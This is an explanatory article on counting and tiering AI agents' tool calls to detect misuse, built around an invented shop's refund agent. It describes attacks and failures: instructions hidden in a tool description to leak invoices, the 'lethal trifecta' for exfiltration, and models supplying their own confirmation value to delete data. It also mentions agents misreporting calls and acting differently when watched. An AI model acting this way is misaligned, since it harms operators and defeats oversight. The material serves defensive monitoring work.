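# Monitoring AI Agents' Tool Use by Risk Level

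## What tool-call monitoring is and who can do it

Tool-call monitoring is the practice of recording the actions that AI agents take through software, counting them by kind, and investigating changes in the counts. An agent here is an AI system that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task, and is nearly always a language model with some ordinary software around it. A tool is a function the agent can call to read from, compute on or change something outside the model, such as a database query, a shell command or a payment. Organisations that deploy agents can group these tools by how much harm each could do, count the calls to each group, and investigate a sudden rise in calls to the dangerous ones. How strong a sign of misuse a rise is depends on what else could have caused it and on how much of the agent's work the person monitoring it can see.

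### One refund, five calls

A hypothetical online shop has a customer-support agent that handles 2,000 sessions a day and makes 20,000 tool calls, an average of ten per session. A customer writes that her kettle arrived with a cracked lid and that she wants her money back. The language model can't access the shop's records directly, so it first makes a tool call, which is a short structured request to run one tool with given arguments. Here the tool is a customer lookup and the argument is her email address. The software around the model runs the lookup and adds the result to the text that the model reads next.

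The agent then makes a second call to look up the order, which is one kettle at €42, delivered on Tuesday. It makes a third call to search the returns policy for goods damaged in transit, and a fourth to check whether the shop has already refunded this order, which it hasn't. The fifth call sends the order number and the amount to the payment system, and €42 leaves the shop's account. The agent writes back to the customer only after this payment.

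The five calls make up one session, meaning all the calls an agent makes in one run of work for one user or task. The trace is the ordered record of the session's messages, calls, results and times. The first four calls only read information, while the fifth moved money. Because calls differ in this way, organisations sort tools into low, medium and high risk tiers before they count anything.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "tool" more broadly, to mean the whole external system or platform that the agent deals with, so the payment company's entire service would be one tool. The narrower sense is better for counting, because the same payment service may offer both a harmless balance check and a refund.

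### Four causes of the same rise

Suppose the invented shop's agent issues about 200 refunds on an ordinary day, and one Thursday it issues 400.

The cause could be misuse, meaning that somebody is using the agent for a harmful or unauthorised purpose. That could be the agent's own users, such as a ring of fraudsters who have worked out which story about a damaged parcel gets the money. It could also be an outsider who has taken control of the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a document that the agent reads.

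It could also be misconfiguration, a wrong setting that lets the agent do something it should not. On Wednesday night an engineer connected the test copy of the agent to the live payment system, and 200 test refunds went out as real ones.

The model may be making a mistake, even if the settings are fine and nobody means any harm. For example, if the payment system is responding slowly, the model could treat each delay as a failure, and the agent would send every refund twice. Or only the workload may have changed. If the warehouse packed a pallet of kettles badly, twice as many customers could have cracked lids, and all 400 refunds would be correct.

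These four Thursdays look identical on a chart of daily refunds, but the shop would want to call the police about one of them and do nothing about another.

Real cases are harder to separate than the examples. Misconfiguration often makes misuse possible, as when fraudsters discover that a spending limit is missing, and then both are present. To classify a case, a reviewer can ask what would have stopped the extra calls. If the settings that the shop meant to have would have stopped them, there is a misconfiguration, whatever else is going on. If a person was steering the agent towards something they had no right to, there is misuse. If neither is true and the calls were still wrong, the model made a mistake. "Mistake" may sound too mild when a model pursues a goal nobody gave it, but such cases should be counted as mistakes because no person intended them and no setting was wrong.

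A count can also stay steady when something goes badly wrong. A refund of €4,200 where €42 was due adds only one to the total. If a fraudster keeps to three refunds a day, the increase is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

### Where the method comes from

Security researchers were comparing a program's recorded actions with its usual ones decades before language models existed. The closest precursor of the tool call is the system call, a request that a running program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) traced the system calls of the mail program sendmail while it handled 112 test messages, and recorded which calls followed which within a short window. They then traced the program under attack and measured the share of call pairs that were not in that record. Every successful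 attack they traced produced some of these unrecorded pairs.

A fault with no attacker involved also produced mismatches: when two mailboxes forwarded the same message to each other in an endless loop, 1.8 per cent of the pairs mismatched (with a window of six calls), six times the 0.3 per cent for one of the successful break-ins. Forrest and colleagues expected their method to miss an intruder using another person's account. The method also ignored the arguments of each call, so it would miss a case like the €4,200 refund.

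Another reason to be careful with the analogy is that a language model doesn't make its calls at fixed places in code. Forrest and colleagues expected stable patterns because the code of most programs is static and does make its system calls at fixed places. A language model may settle one cracked-kettle case in five calls and the next in eight, so each organisation has to measure how much its own agent's counts vary. Staged examples may not be enough for that. In the follow-up work, *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) collected normal behaviour in a live user environment as well as from staged runs.

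Behaviour analytics came to address the misuse of valid accounts, whether by their owners or by someone else. It looks for unusual activity by staff on an organisation's computers. In *Detecting insider threats in a real corporate database of computer usage activity*, a team from the contractor SAIC and four universities searched a real company's monitoring records for malicious acts inserted by a red team, people playing the part of the attacker. Their algorithms drew on suspected scenarios of insider abuse and on statistical patterns. In *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, Young, Memory and colleagues then tried a prototype on eight months of real activity, with scenarios its developers had not foreseen, and reported that it could detect a large variety of them. Inserted cases give researchers a known right answer, which real records seldom do, but nobody can say whether they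 are easier or harder to detect than genuine ones.

An agent here is more like an employee than a mail program. It holds valid credentials and usually has permission for each call it makes, so misuse shows up, if at all, in the number or combination of calls.

Chan and colleagues applied these ideas to AI agents in 2024. They proposed real-time monitoring, which flags problem behaviour as it happens; activity logs, which keep certain inputs and outputs for later investigation; and identifiers, which mark a request as coming from an agent. Real-time monitoring requires an immediate decision, so they thought it best suited to clear rules, such as limits on permitted tools or caps on use. They mentioned flagging anomalies in only one sentence. They ran no experiments and called for more research on the measures rather than immediate adoption.

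Counting calls by tier draws on both proposals. It needs a stored record, but the count itself requires only the tool, time and session of each call. Limiting the record to these details leaves out much private material, and Chan and colleagues recommend matching the detail of data collection to the risk of the activity. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) gives as a reason for optimism that developers can design agents, unlike human staff, to produce detailed records of their own activity automatically. It also acknowledges that visibility into agents remains limited, partly because they operate too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring.

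### Who sees which calls

The invented shop sees the most. It operates the agent, so it is what Chan and colleagues call the deployer, and a deployer can by default see all the inputs and outputs of its agents. The shop can compare the refund with the customer's complaint and the returns policy. It also knows, or can find out, what the settings should have been and whether the warehouse had problems that week. Nobody else has the information to tell the four causes apart, so most of the work falls to the deployer. But the shop can't see what happens at other shops. If the same fraudsters are targeting thirty of them, each sees only its own small rise in refunds.

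The payment company, which provides the refund tool, sees only one of the five calls. It sees a request from the shop's account to refund €42 on a certain order, but nothing about the kettle. Without an identifier on the request, it may not know that an agent was involved. But it also sees the refunds of every merchant it serves, so it could notice a pattern across the thirty shops. Chan and colleagues expect deployers' logs to be better for understanding how a tool affects an agent's overall behaviour, and tool providers' logs to be better for understanding the effects of the tool itself. A tool provider can also reject requests, such as those from agents without a trusted identifier. Chan and colleagues note that an agent could get round this by using the service as a human would, instead of through the interface meant for agents.

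The company that hosts the language model has the widest view of agents. The model writes each tool call as text and usually reads the result as text, so the host can see calls across all its customers. It is well placed to notice if a trick that works on one shop's agent spreads to dozens of others within a day. But it can't know that a shop caps refunds at €50 unless the shop says so in the model's instructions. The host may also have agreed to keep no records. Chan and colleagues found that cloud providers were already offering some customers language models without logging, subject to real-time monitoring for abuse. A shop that runs a downloadable model on its own machines has no outside host.

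A regulator sees what the others publish or report. Chan and colleagues sketch how it might learn more in the case of a financial scam. After third parties report an agent, the regulator matches the identifier on the agent's transactions to a file describing the agent, then asks the deployer to investigate or shut it down. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) advises governments to support standards for such identifiers and to work with agent developers early on to understand how agents behave. As a precedent in finance, the US commodities regulator collects identifying information on traders above a set size, which lets it add up activity across accounts and brokers. A regulator of AI agents that wanted refund counts from the thirty shops would first need the shops or the payment company to produce them.

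### How mature the practice is

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), a survey of the field of monitoring AI systems in use. Rao, Keller and colleagues started from 23 papers and a draft set of categories, drawn up with some help from three language models. They took the draft through three workshops in April and May 2025 and widened the reading to 87 papers, with a cutoff in June 2025. Two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks by theme. The workshops drew 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 people from a larger consortium, which adds up to 216, although the paper gives the total as over 250. Nobody recorded the sessions, and the quotations come from notes. The researchers tested no monitoring methods, so the survey is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult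 but not of which methods work.

They arrived at six categories of monitoring, each with a guiding question.

| Category | Guiding question | Use of tool-call counts (not part of NIST's list) |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Some: repeated calls can point to a model's mistake |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Some: call volumes show load and outages |
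| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Very little |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | The main use |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Some: calls to tools that a rule restricts |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | None directly |

Misconfiguration has no category of its own. A test agent connected to the live payment system is a functional failure, a security vulnerability and quite possibly a breach of company rules. If separate teams monitor these categories, each could easily leave the problem to the others.

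Rao and colleagues describe best practices, validated methodologies and common terminology as all "nascent". Several of the gaps they list directly affect counting calls. Workshop participants wanted baselines, and thresholds for how much deviation should trigger a review. They had trouble keeping logs across distributed infrastructure, where the parts of one system run in different places. One participant found it unclear what the plan was after an anomaly was detected. Others didn't know which AI systems their colleagues were using, including on personal devices, so even the deployer's view is incomplete. The one barrier that Rao and colleagues single out for security monitoring is deceptive behaviour, where a model acts differently when it detects that someone is watching.

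Practitioners also have not settled whether monitoring should be based on the level of risk or the particular use case. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the survey, lists this among the open questions. An organisation that sorts its tools by the harm they could do in its own business is in effect trying to do both.

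## Sorting tools into risk tiers

Most people would agree that a refund at the invented shop belongs in a higher risk tier than a search of the returns policy. They would agree less about the customer lookup, which changes nothing but shows where somebody lives. An organisation can work through its tools in five steps:

1. List every tool the agent can reach.
2. Name each tool's owner and record its permissions.
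3. Score the harm the tool could do.
4. Assign a tier from the scores.
5. Set a date for reviewing the entry.

The finished list is the tool catalogue.

### Building the catalogue

The list has to cover everything the agent can reach, including tools its designers never meant it to use. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard. A program called a server offers the tools, and the application that runs the agent requests a list of them. Under the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the server's list may change over time and may differ with the credentials sent with the request. The shop should therefore request the server's list every day, using the live agent's credentials. Servers can announce changes, but only to applications that have subscribed. The shop has to add by hand any tools that don't come through MCP,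 such as a shell built into the agent's software.

A tool's name is unique only within its server, so two servers may each offer a tool called "search", and even the servers' names may clash. If the shop tallied calls by tool name alone, it could count harmless policy searches together with searches of customer records. The shop should give each server a unique identifier and record it alongside the tool's name.

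A tool's owner is the person who can explain what it is for and who last changed it when something goes wrong, such as refunds doubling. Its permissions are what its credentials allow, for example refunds on any order or only on orders from the past month. Microsoft recommends documenting an owner for every third-party server before it goes live. It also advises organisations to turn off "Allow all" and enable only the tools an agent needs.

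Scheduled reviews alone catch some changes too late. Microsoft describes an attack on a finance team whose agent uses an outside service to check suppliers' bank details. A developer hides an instruction in the tool's description, the text the model reads to decide how to use the tool. The instruction tells the agent to attach a summary of the last thirty unpaid invoices to each request. The tool's name and the summary shown to people stay the same, so nothing prompts a fresh review. A simple defence is to store a fingerprint of every description and list of parameters, and to reopen the entry when the fingerprint changes. This won't catch a change in the code behind an unchanged description. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) covers such mismatches and recommends consistency checks before an agent gets access to a tool. Reviewers can repeat these checks at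 each scheduled review.

### What to score

In January 2025 NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) held a workshop with about 140 experts on how to classify agents' tools. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published that August, sets out two taxonomies. One sorts tools by function. Perception tools, such as databases and internet search, take in information. Reasoning tools, such as calculators and memory, help the model work something out. Action tools affect the environment directly. They include logins, running code, phone calls and dealings with other agents. This taxonomy is most useful for checking that the catalogue has no gaps.

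The other taxonomy tracks risk more closely. It combines the tool's permissions (read only, constrained write, or write) with whether the environment is trusted. For example, a coding agent in a trusted repository can write freely. An agent that does research on the open web only reads, but its environment is untrusted because anyone may have planted instructions in a page.

Workshop participants also suggested classifying tools by the severity of the possible harm, whether an action can be reversed, and how much the agent can decide without a person stepping in. NIST warns that a risk-based taxonomy depends on the conditions of deployment. Therefore, no standards body can give the shop a finished list of tiers.

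The research coalition Partnership on AI arrived at similar criteria in September 2025. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* names three factors: the stakes of an agent's actions, their reversibility, and the agent's "affordances", meaning what its design lets it do, such as choosing and chaining tools freely. It lists financial transactions, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. These factors describe whole agents, but most of them carry over to single tools. Here are the combined criteria for two of the invented shop's tools:

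| Criterion | Customer lookup | Refund |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Could expose a home address | Could lose money, and a lot of it if repeated |
| Reversibility | Nobody can take back a disclosure | The shop seldom gets the money back |
| Read or write | Read | Write |
| Environment | The shop's own records, though customers type some of the fields | The shop's payment account |
| Freedom to act | No approval | No approval up to €50 |

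The criteria conflict over the customer lookup. Partnership on AI counts access to sensitive personal data as high-stakes, while many tiering schemes put all read-only tools in the lowest tier. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) uses five levels, with read-only tools that have no side effects at level 1, access to sensitive data at level 3, and severe privacy loss at level 5. The shop has to decide for itself how to rank the lookup, which is one of its busiest tools.

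Reversibility is also harder to score than it looks. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends a supplier an offer and then withdraws it. The withdrawal works, but the supplier has already acted on the offer. A reviewer should ask whether undoing the call would also undo what other people did because of it, which is usually not the case for an email.

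A sensible way to combine the scores is to rate each tool by its worst plausible call rather than its average one. A tool is high-risk if one call could do serious harm that the shop can't undo, and low-risk if no call could do more than trivial harm. Everything else is medium. Freedom to act is better kept in a separate column. If it affected the tier, removing an approval step would move thousands of calls into the high tier at once, and the chart would show a spike even though the agent's behavior hadn't changed.

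### Ways of assigning the tier

A person who knows the business is the obvious choice to sort a catalogue of ten tools into risk tiers. She knows that the courier's website is outside the shop's control and that the database account has more rights than it needs. But she can't read 20,000 calls a day, and a company with thousands of tools will look for a faster method.

Rules based on tool names and schemas (a schema is the formal description of a tool's parameters) are easy to run and predictable. A rule might mark as high-risk any tool whose name contains "delete", "send" or "pay". *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to distrust such rules. The researchers took 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry and wrote an extractor that flagged possibly destructive tools by their verbs, descriptions and declared hints, among other signs. They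 called a tool destructive if some call to it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. In 40 repositories whose tools they listed in full, the extractor failed to flag 83 per cent of the destructive tools. Some of these were tools it never found in the code, a problem that an organisation with a full list of its tools would not have, but the result is still poor for carefully developed rules.

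MCP servers can also declare the risk of their own tools, through four optional hints.

| Hint | What a "true" value declares | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something, not only add to it | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties | True |

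These hints map neatly onto tiers: read-only tools go into low, non-destructive writes into medium and the rest into high. But anybody can publish a server and mark a file-deleting tool as read-only, so the specification requires applications to treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of Model Context Protocol's documentation for its C# library, states that applications should never base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers. During the original design discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered what use a hint would be if nobody could trust it. In a March 2026 review, the protocol's maintainers suggest that a company running its own servers can base policy on the hints, but that hints from an unknown server are "informational at best" (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

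Yao and colleagues found errors in both directions. They paired destructive tools with 25 popular applications and examined what would happen if every application sought approval for any tool not marked read-only or non-destructive. In 5.4 per cent of the pairs, the call would still run without approval because the tool's own hints marked it as safe. The policy would also produce many needless approval requests. Among tools that the extractor had wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of pairs in which the application asks the user would rise from 32.5 to 82.6 per cent. A high tier based on the hints would likewise fill up with harmless tools. The shop can use hints to draft its tiers, but it should be more willing to raise a tool's tier because of a hint than to lower it.

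A language model can sort tools using the same material a person would read. *RATION* (2026) gives a model each tool's name, description and parameters and has it label the tool "read", "write" or "execute". The label's reliability therefore depends on the description. Yao and colleagues also gave two models the source code, and the models' labels for destructiveness matched those of human annotators on 51 of the 56 tools the annotators were sure about.

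A model can also classify each call in its context. For example, it could flag a €42 refund for a €9 mug but not for a kettle that cost €42. Yao and colleagues found that the coding agent Qwen Code already relies on a model by default to decide which calls may run. At the shop, classifying every call this way would take up to 20,000 extra model requests a day. The conversation may also contain text written by an attacker, which could mislead the classifier as easily as the agent. *RATION* reduces that danger at one step, where a model picks the task category, and so the risk policy, by matching the trusted user's request to a list. When the supplier updates the classifying model, the labels may also shift, so the number of high-risk calls could jump without any change in what the agent does.

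### Reading the tier from the model's activations

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) tried to predict a tool call's risk tier before the model had written the call. They used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict something from a model's activations, the lists of numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. The models were GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, which both have downloadable weights, and the data were records of multi-step agent tasks from an NVIDIA dataset. They cut each record off just before the agent's next action and averaged the activations at several layers over the last 32 tokens, or word fragments.

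They then passed the averages through sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often label these features, and several of those that best predicted risk in Gemma related to passwords and logging in. One probe used the features to predict whether the next step needed a tool, and was right 75.3 per cent of the time for GPT-OSS and 71.4 per cent for Gemma. A separate probe predicted the call's risk tier. Low meant mostly reading and lookup, medium meant limited writing, and high covered authentication, outbound communication and dangerous execution.

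The tier probe was right on 90.3 per cent of calls for GPT-OSS and 88.5 per cent for Gemma. These figures flatter it, because most calls in the data were low-risk. The GPT-OSS results on held-out data were as follows:

| True tier | Predicted low | Predicted medium | Predicted high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (876 calls) | 818 | 40 | 18 |
| Medium (42 calls) | 16 | 24 | 2 |
| High (69 calls) | 17 | 3 | 49 |

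A probe that labelled every call "low" would have been right 88.8 per cent of the time. Macro-F1 is a fairer measure because it counts both missed cases and false alarms in each tier, then gives the three tiers equal weight. The probe's macro-F1 was 0.64 for GPT-OSS and 0.62 for Gemma, out of a possible 1. It did worst on the medium tier, where only 24 of the 67 calls that the GPT-OSS probe labelled medium belonged.

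A correct total can hide errors in classifying individual calls. In the table, the probe predicted 69 high-risk calls and there were 69, but 20 of its predictions were wrong. The totals matched only because the false alarms happened to equal the misses. If low-risk traffic doubled and the error rates stayed the same, the false alarms from that traffic would double too, raising the predicted high-risk count from 69 to 87 with no increase in actual high-risk calls.

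Tatsat and Shater assigned the true tiers by keyword groups, so the probe learned to reproduce a set of rules, including any mistakes in them. A deployer who can wait until the model has written the call could apply those rules directly and reproduce the tiers exactly. The probe's advantages are that it works slightly earlier and that a reviewer can inspect its features. However, probes on the raw activations predicted somewhat better on the held-out data than probes on the autoencoder features. The tier probe also transferred less well to another benchmark than the probe that predicts whether a tool is needed. Deployers who use a model through a hosting company usually can't see its activations. For now, this is a research method that few deployers could use to build a catalogue.

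### Tools whose risk lies in the arguments

All the methods that label a tool only once work poorly for general-purpose tools. A shell runs whatever command the model writes, so one call may list a folder's files and the next may delete them. A browser can open a courier's tracking page or fill in a payment form. If the catalogue puts the shell in the high tier, every harmless listing adds to the high-risk count, which makes the deletions harder to spot. If it puts the shell in the low tier, the high-risk count leaves out the deletions.

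PolicyLayer's *MCP tool risk levels*, a catalogue from a company that sells controls on tool calls, cautiously rates a tool as high risk when its effects depend on its arguments. The company classifies tools by their names, descriptions and schemas, and places about 8 per cent of those it lists in this group. The rule is reasonable for deciding what to block but crude for counting.

The alternative is to assign a risk tier to each call, meaning the tool together with its arguments. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) assigns calls to four tiers, R0 to R3, based on whether a call can be reversed and how far its effects reach. Creating an email draft is R1, and sending it to somebody outside the organisation is R2. The same tool can be R0 for a narrow read and R2 or R3 when broader arguments extend its reach.

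*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a working system that sorts tool calls by risk. Aegis sits between the agent and its tools and checks every call before it runs. It first extracts all the text from the arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep, and treats the call as suspicious if it has to cut any text off. It then compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories, including commands smuggled into database queries, attempts to reach password files, and large amounts of data being sent to an outside address. What it finds in the arguments takes priority over keywords in the tool's name, so a harmless name can't get a dangerous call through. Finally, it checks the call against the organisation's policies. Aegis lets low- and medium-risk calls through, holds high-risk and critical ones for a person to review, and blocks calls that break a policy.

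In tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a set that Yuan and colleagues compiled. It wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2 per cent, and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which hardly matters next to the second or more that a language model takes. The delay and false alarms are more informative than the perfect score, because the attacks came from documented techniques of the sort the patterns target. Blocking them all is weak evidence that Aegis would stop new ones, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss unseen variants. All six false alarms were legitimate database queries that contained an "or" condition. At the invented shop's volume, the same rate would produce 240 false flags a day, more than the number of refunds.

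Pattern matching also misses harmful tool calls that contain no suspicious text, such as a refund of €4,200 for a €42 kettle. To catch them, a shop has to write rules about its own business, such as a limit on refund amounts or a check that the recipient of an email is the customer in the session.

Some dangers arise only when calls are combined. The MCP maintainers point to what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. An attacker who controls a web page or an incoming email can then have the agent fetch the data and send it out, though each call may deserve a low or medium tier by itself. Microsoft observes the same about the poisoned invoice tool, where every action was within the agent's normal limits. The catalogue should therefore also record which tools read private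 data, which bring in outside text and which can send things out, so that the shop can count the sessions that combine all three.

### Ten tools, two tierings

The support agent and all the numbers in this example are invented. The agent has ten tools. Nine have a narrow purpose, and one runs any database query that the model writes. The table compares two ways of assigning risk tiers. The first gives each tool a single tier based on its worst plausible call, and the second also takes the call's arguments into account. Both treat reading as low-risk.

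| Tool | Calls a day | Tier by tool | Tier by call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 5,100 | Low | Low |
| Look up customer | 4,000 | Low | Low |
| Search returns policy | 3,600 | Low | Low |
| Track parcel on courier's website | 2,600 | Low | Low |
| Check refund status | 1,000 | Low | Low |
| Add note to customer's file | 1,700 | Medium | Medium |
| Create return label | 100 | Medium | Medium |
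| Send email | 900 | High | Medium; high if the recipient isn't the customer (15 calls) |
| Run database query | 800 | High | Low; high if it changes data or returns more than 100 customers' records (5 calls) |
| Issue refund | 200 | High | High |
| **High-risk calls** | | **1,900** | **220** |

Both tierings are defensible. Tiering by tool accounts for the risk that one bad query could wipe out the order history, and nobody has to write and maintain rules about arguments. Tiering by call reserves the high tier for calls that somebody might want to look at. But one count is more than eight times the other for the same agent on the same day. A shop that followed Partnership on AI on sensitive data and moved the customer lookup into the high tier would get a high-risk count of 5,900 under tiering by tool. High-risk counts from two companies are therefore comparable only if their rules are the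 same.

The choice also affects which problems are visible. Suppose refunds double from 200 to 400 on Thursday and nothing else changes. Under tiering by tool, the high-risk count rises 11 per cent, from 1,900 to 2,100, which could be mistaken for a busy day. Under tiering by call, it rises 91 per cent, from 220 to 420.

Suppose instead that someone tricks the agent into copying customer records through the database tool, one at a time, with 400 extra queries. Tiering by tool shows a rise of 21 per cent. Tiering by call shows no such rise, because any query that reads fewer than 100 records counts as low risk, and each of these reads only one.

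Weighting the tools does not avoid the choice. *Recursive Governance* (2026) weights tools from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for irreversible writes, and warns that a plain sum lets a large number of harmless tools dominate an agent's score. Summing over calls has the same problem. With those weights, the shop's 13,700 daily reads through its four internal lookup tools would add 6,850 points a day and its refunds only 1,000, so a modest change in order lookups could hide a doubling of refunds.

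Tiering by call is the better basis for this shop's alerts, provided the shop tracks the total number of database queries separately. For each call, the shop should store the tool, the relevant details of the arguments, and the version of the rules that produced the tier. It can then recount past weeks whenever the rules change, so that nobody mistakes the effect of a new rule for a change in behaviour.

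### Permission lists

A permission list states what the agent may do, whereas a tier describes what a call could do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes such lists as one of 14 metrics for companies that use AI to develop AI. Each list names the actions an AI system may take, the human review or approval each one needs, and important exceptions. A shop could use the same format to let its support agent refund up to €50 by itself and more with a supervisor's approval, email only the customer in the session, and read the order database but not change it.

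The list is useful once the shop compares it with what the agent's credentials permit and what the agent has done. For example, the database account may have permission to delete tables. This is a misconfiguration that a chart of tool calls would not reveal, because the agent has never deleted anything. If the agent has emailed people other than the customer, enforcement of the list has failed. If a permission on the list has gone unused for months, the shop can probably withdraw it.

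A permission that goes unused in a 30-day record is probably unnecessary, but some permissions exist for rare events. If a product recall comes once a year at an unpredictable time, a 30-day record has about an 8 per cent chance of including one. The tool's owner should decide whether to keep the permission, using the record as evidence.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues also caution that formal permissions may differ from practice, because exceptions may be easy to get and approval may be a formality. Yao and colleagues examined 41 open-source applications and developer kits that connect agents to MCP tools, and 32 had no approval step in their default setup. Some servers require a confirmation value in the call itself, but the model can supply it. In one test, the researchers planted an instruction to delete a note without mentioning the confirmation value. Models attempted the deletion in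 169 runs, and in 127 of those they supplied the value themselves and deleted the note. An entry that reads "needs approval" should therefore name the person who approves and the software that holds the call until they do.

It is best to remove excess permissions before measuring what is normal. If the shop gives the database tool a read-only account, the tool no longer belongs in the high tier. Under tiering by tool, high-risk calls then drop from 1,900 a day to 1,100, even though the agent is doing the same work.

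## Recording the calls

The catalogue gives each call a tier, but the shop can only count calls it has recorded. A reviewer who has to explain why refunds doubled needs more detail than is needed to count calls, and anything the software didn't save at the time is usually gone.

### What goes into a record

The invented shop's record of the €42 kettle refund could look like this:

| Field | Value | What it is for |
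|---|---|---|
| Time of the call | 1 October 2026, 14:03:22 UTC | Counting by hour or day, and putting calls in order |
| Call identifier | c-5531, first attempt | Telling a new call from a repeat of an old one |
| Agent and version | support-agent 3.8 | Checking whether a change began with a new release |
| User | Customer 58213 | Finding many refunds to one person |
| Session | s-90417, call 5 | Reading the refund together with the four calls before it |
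| Tool and version | payments/issue-refund 2.1 | Counting by tool, and noticing when a tool changes |
| Tier at the time | High, under version 12 of the rules | Counting by tier |
| Arguments | Order 77120, €42.00 | Comparing the amount with the order |
| Result | Succeeded, refund r-8804 | Separating refunds paid from refunds attempted |
| Approval | Not needed (under €50) | Checking that the permission list works |
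| Environment | Production agent, live payment system | Telling tests from real work |

The version field should cover everything that can change the agent's behaviour, including the model, its written instructions and the code. Otherwise, if the model's supplier releases an update on Wednesday and refunds rise on Thursday, the reviewer cannot easily connect the two.

The user field matters because the agent acts for customers but uses the shop's credentials. If the record held only the shop's account name, all 200 refunds would appear to come from one user. *Secure agent tool usage*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends that software check both the agent's identity and the original user's when deciding whether to authorise a call. The shop can record both. It can also number its own sessions, which is harder for companies further from the customer. Anthropic, for example,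 could not link its customers' API calls into sessions when it studied agents' tool use.

Refused calls need records too. If a fraudster asks for €4,200 forty times and a supervisor refuses every request, no money moves and the payment system has no record of the attempts, but the shop would want to know about them.

The environment field has two parts because of cases like the one where an engineer connected the test copy of the agent to the live payment system. If the field had contained only "test", a chart that leaves out test traffic would have hidden 200 real refunds.

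### Where to record calls

The shop can record a call in four places: the agent framework, which is the ordinary software around the model; a gateway that calls pass through on their way to the tools; the tool itself; and the operating system of the machine that runs the agent.

| Place | Good for | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | User, session, conversation, approvals | What the tool does with the call; what scripts do once the agent has started them |
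| Gateway | All calls that pass through it, including those it refuses | Calls that go round it; most of the conversation |
| Tool | What actually changed, whoever made the call | Calls that never arrived; user and session, unless the request includes them |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, network connections | The purpose of an action; anything that happens on another company's machines |

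The framework is the easiest place to start, but ready-made tracing software may leave out the tool calls. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, warns that automatic recording for one common programming platform captures web requests and database queries but not MCP tool calls, so developers have to add those themselves. Without them, the shop's log could show a web request to the payment company but not that it was a refund. The framework can also miss actions taken by scripts. An agent with a shell can make one call that runs a script, and the script can issue 400 refunds. The framework would record only the call that ran the script, while the payment system would record all 400 refunds.

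A gateway is a better place to count calls, because it applies the same format to every agent and runs outside the agent's own process. In AWS's guidance, the gateway checks every call against a written policy before it runs, and its decisions, failed checks and call rates feed into detection. The shop can also work out the risk tier there, since the gateway has the full arguments. But a gateway doesn't record calls to a shell built into the agent, or to a database the agent reaches with its own password. The shop can close much of this gap by giving the passwords only to the gateway, so that direct calls fail.

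The payment system has the best record of what money moved, but the least information about why. When another company runs the tool, the shop can record why the agent made a call but can't see what happened inside the tool. AI Engineer's *Tracing MCP Agents Across the Client–Server Boundary*, based on a talk by Alex Volkov and Benjamin Eckel, describes an agent that fails after gaining Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools, leaving its developer unable to tell whether the fault lies in the agent, the call or the remote server. A proposal for MCP documents how an application can put a trace identifier in the metadata of each call. If the tool's operator also stores the identifier, the two companies can match their records, provided they are willing to share them.

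Some vendors argue that only the operating system gives a trustworthy record. Sysdig, which sells monitoring at that level, claims that its product finds about seven processes for every action in an agent's log, according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*. The announcement calls this an early insight and doesn't give the number of agents or the kind of work they did. The figure is plausible for coding agents, since one shell command often starts several programs, but it doesn't mean that six out of seven actions are missing from the log. It also can't be used to estimate the number of processes from the number of logged actions, because a refund at the invented shop might start no new process, only an encrypted connection to the payment company.

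Sysdig's technology chief, Loris Degioanni, says that an agent can misreport a tool call but can't rewrite its interactions with the system. This is a good argument against relying on a log that the agent's process can edit. It is a weaker argument against relying on a log that a gateway keeps on a separate machine, where the agent can't access it.

The shop would probably do best to count calls at the gateway, get the user and session from the framework, and compare the totals with the payment company's statement. If it gave the agent a shell, it would also need operating-system monitoring.

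### What OpenTelemetry covers

OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and a set of named attributes. Each span can link to the operation that started it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for running a tool, called "execute_tool", and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines one for running an agent. Together they cover about half of the shop's record:

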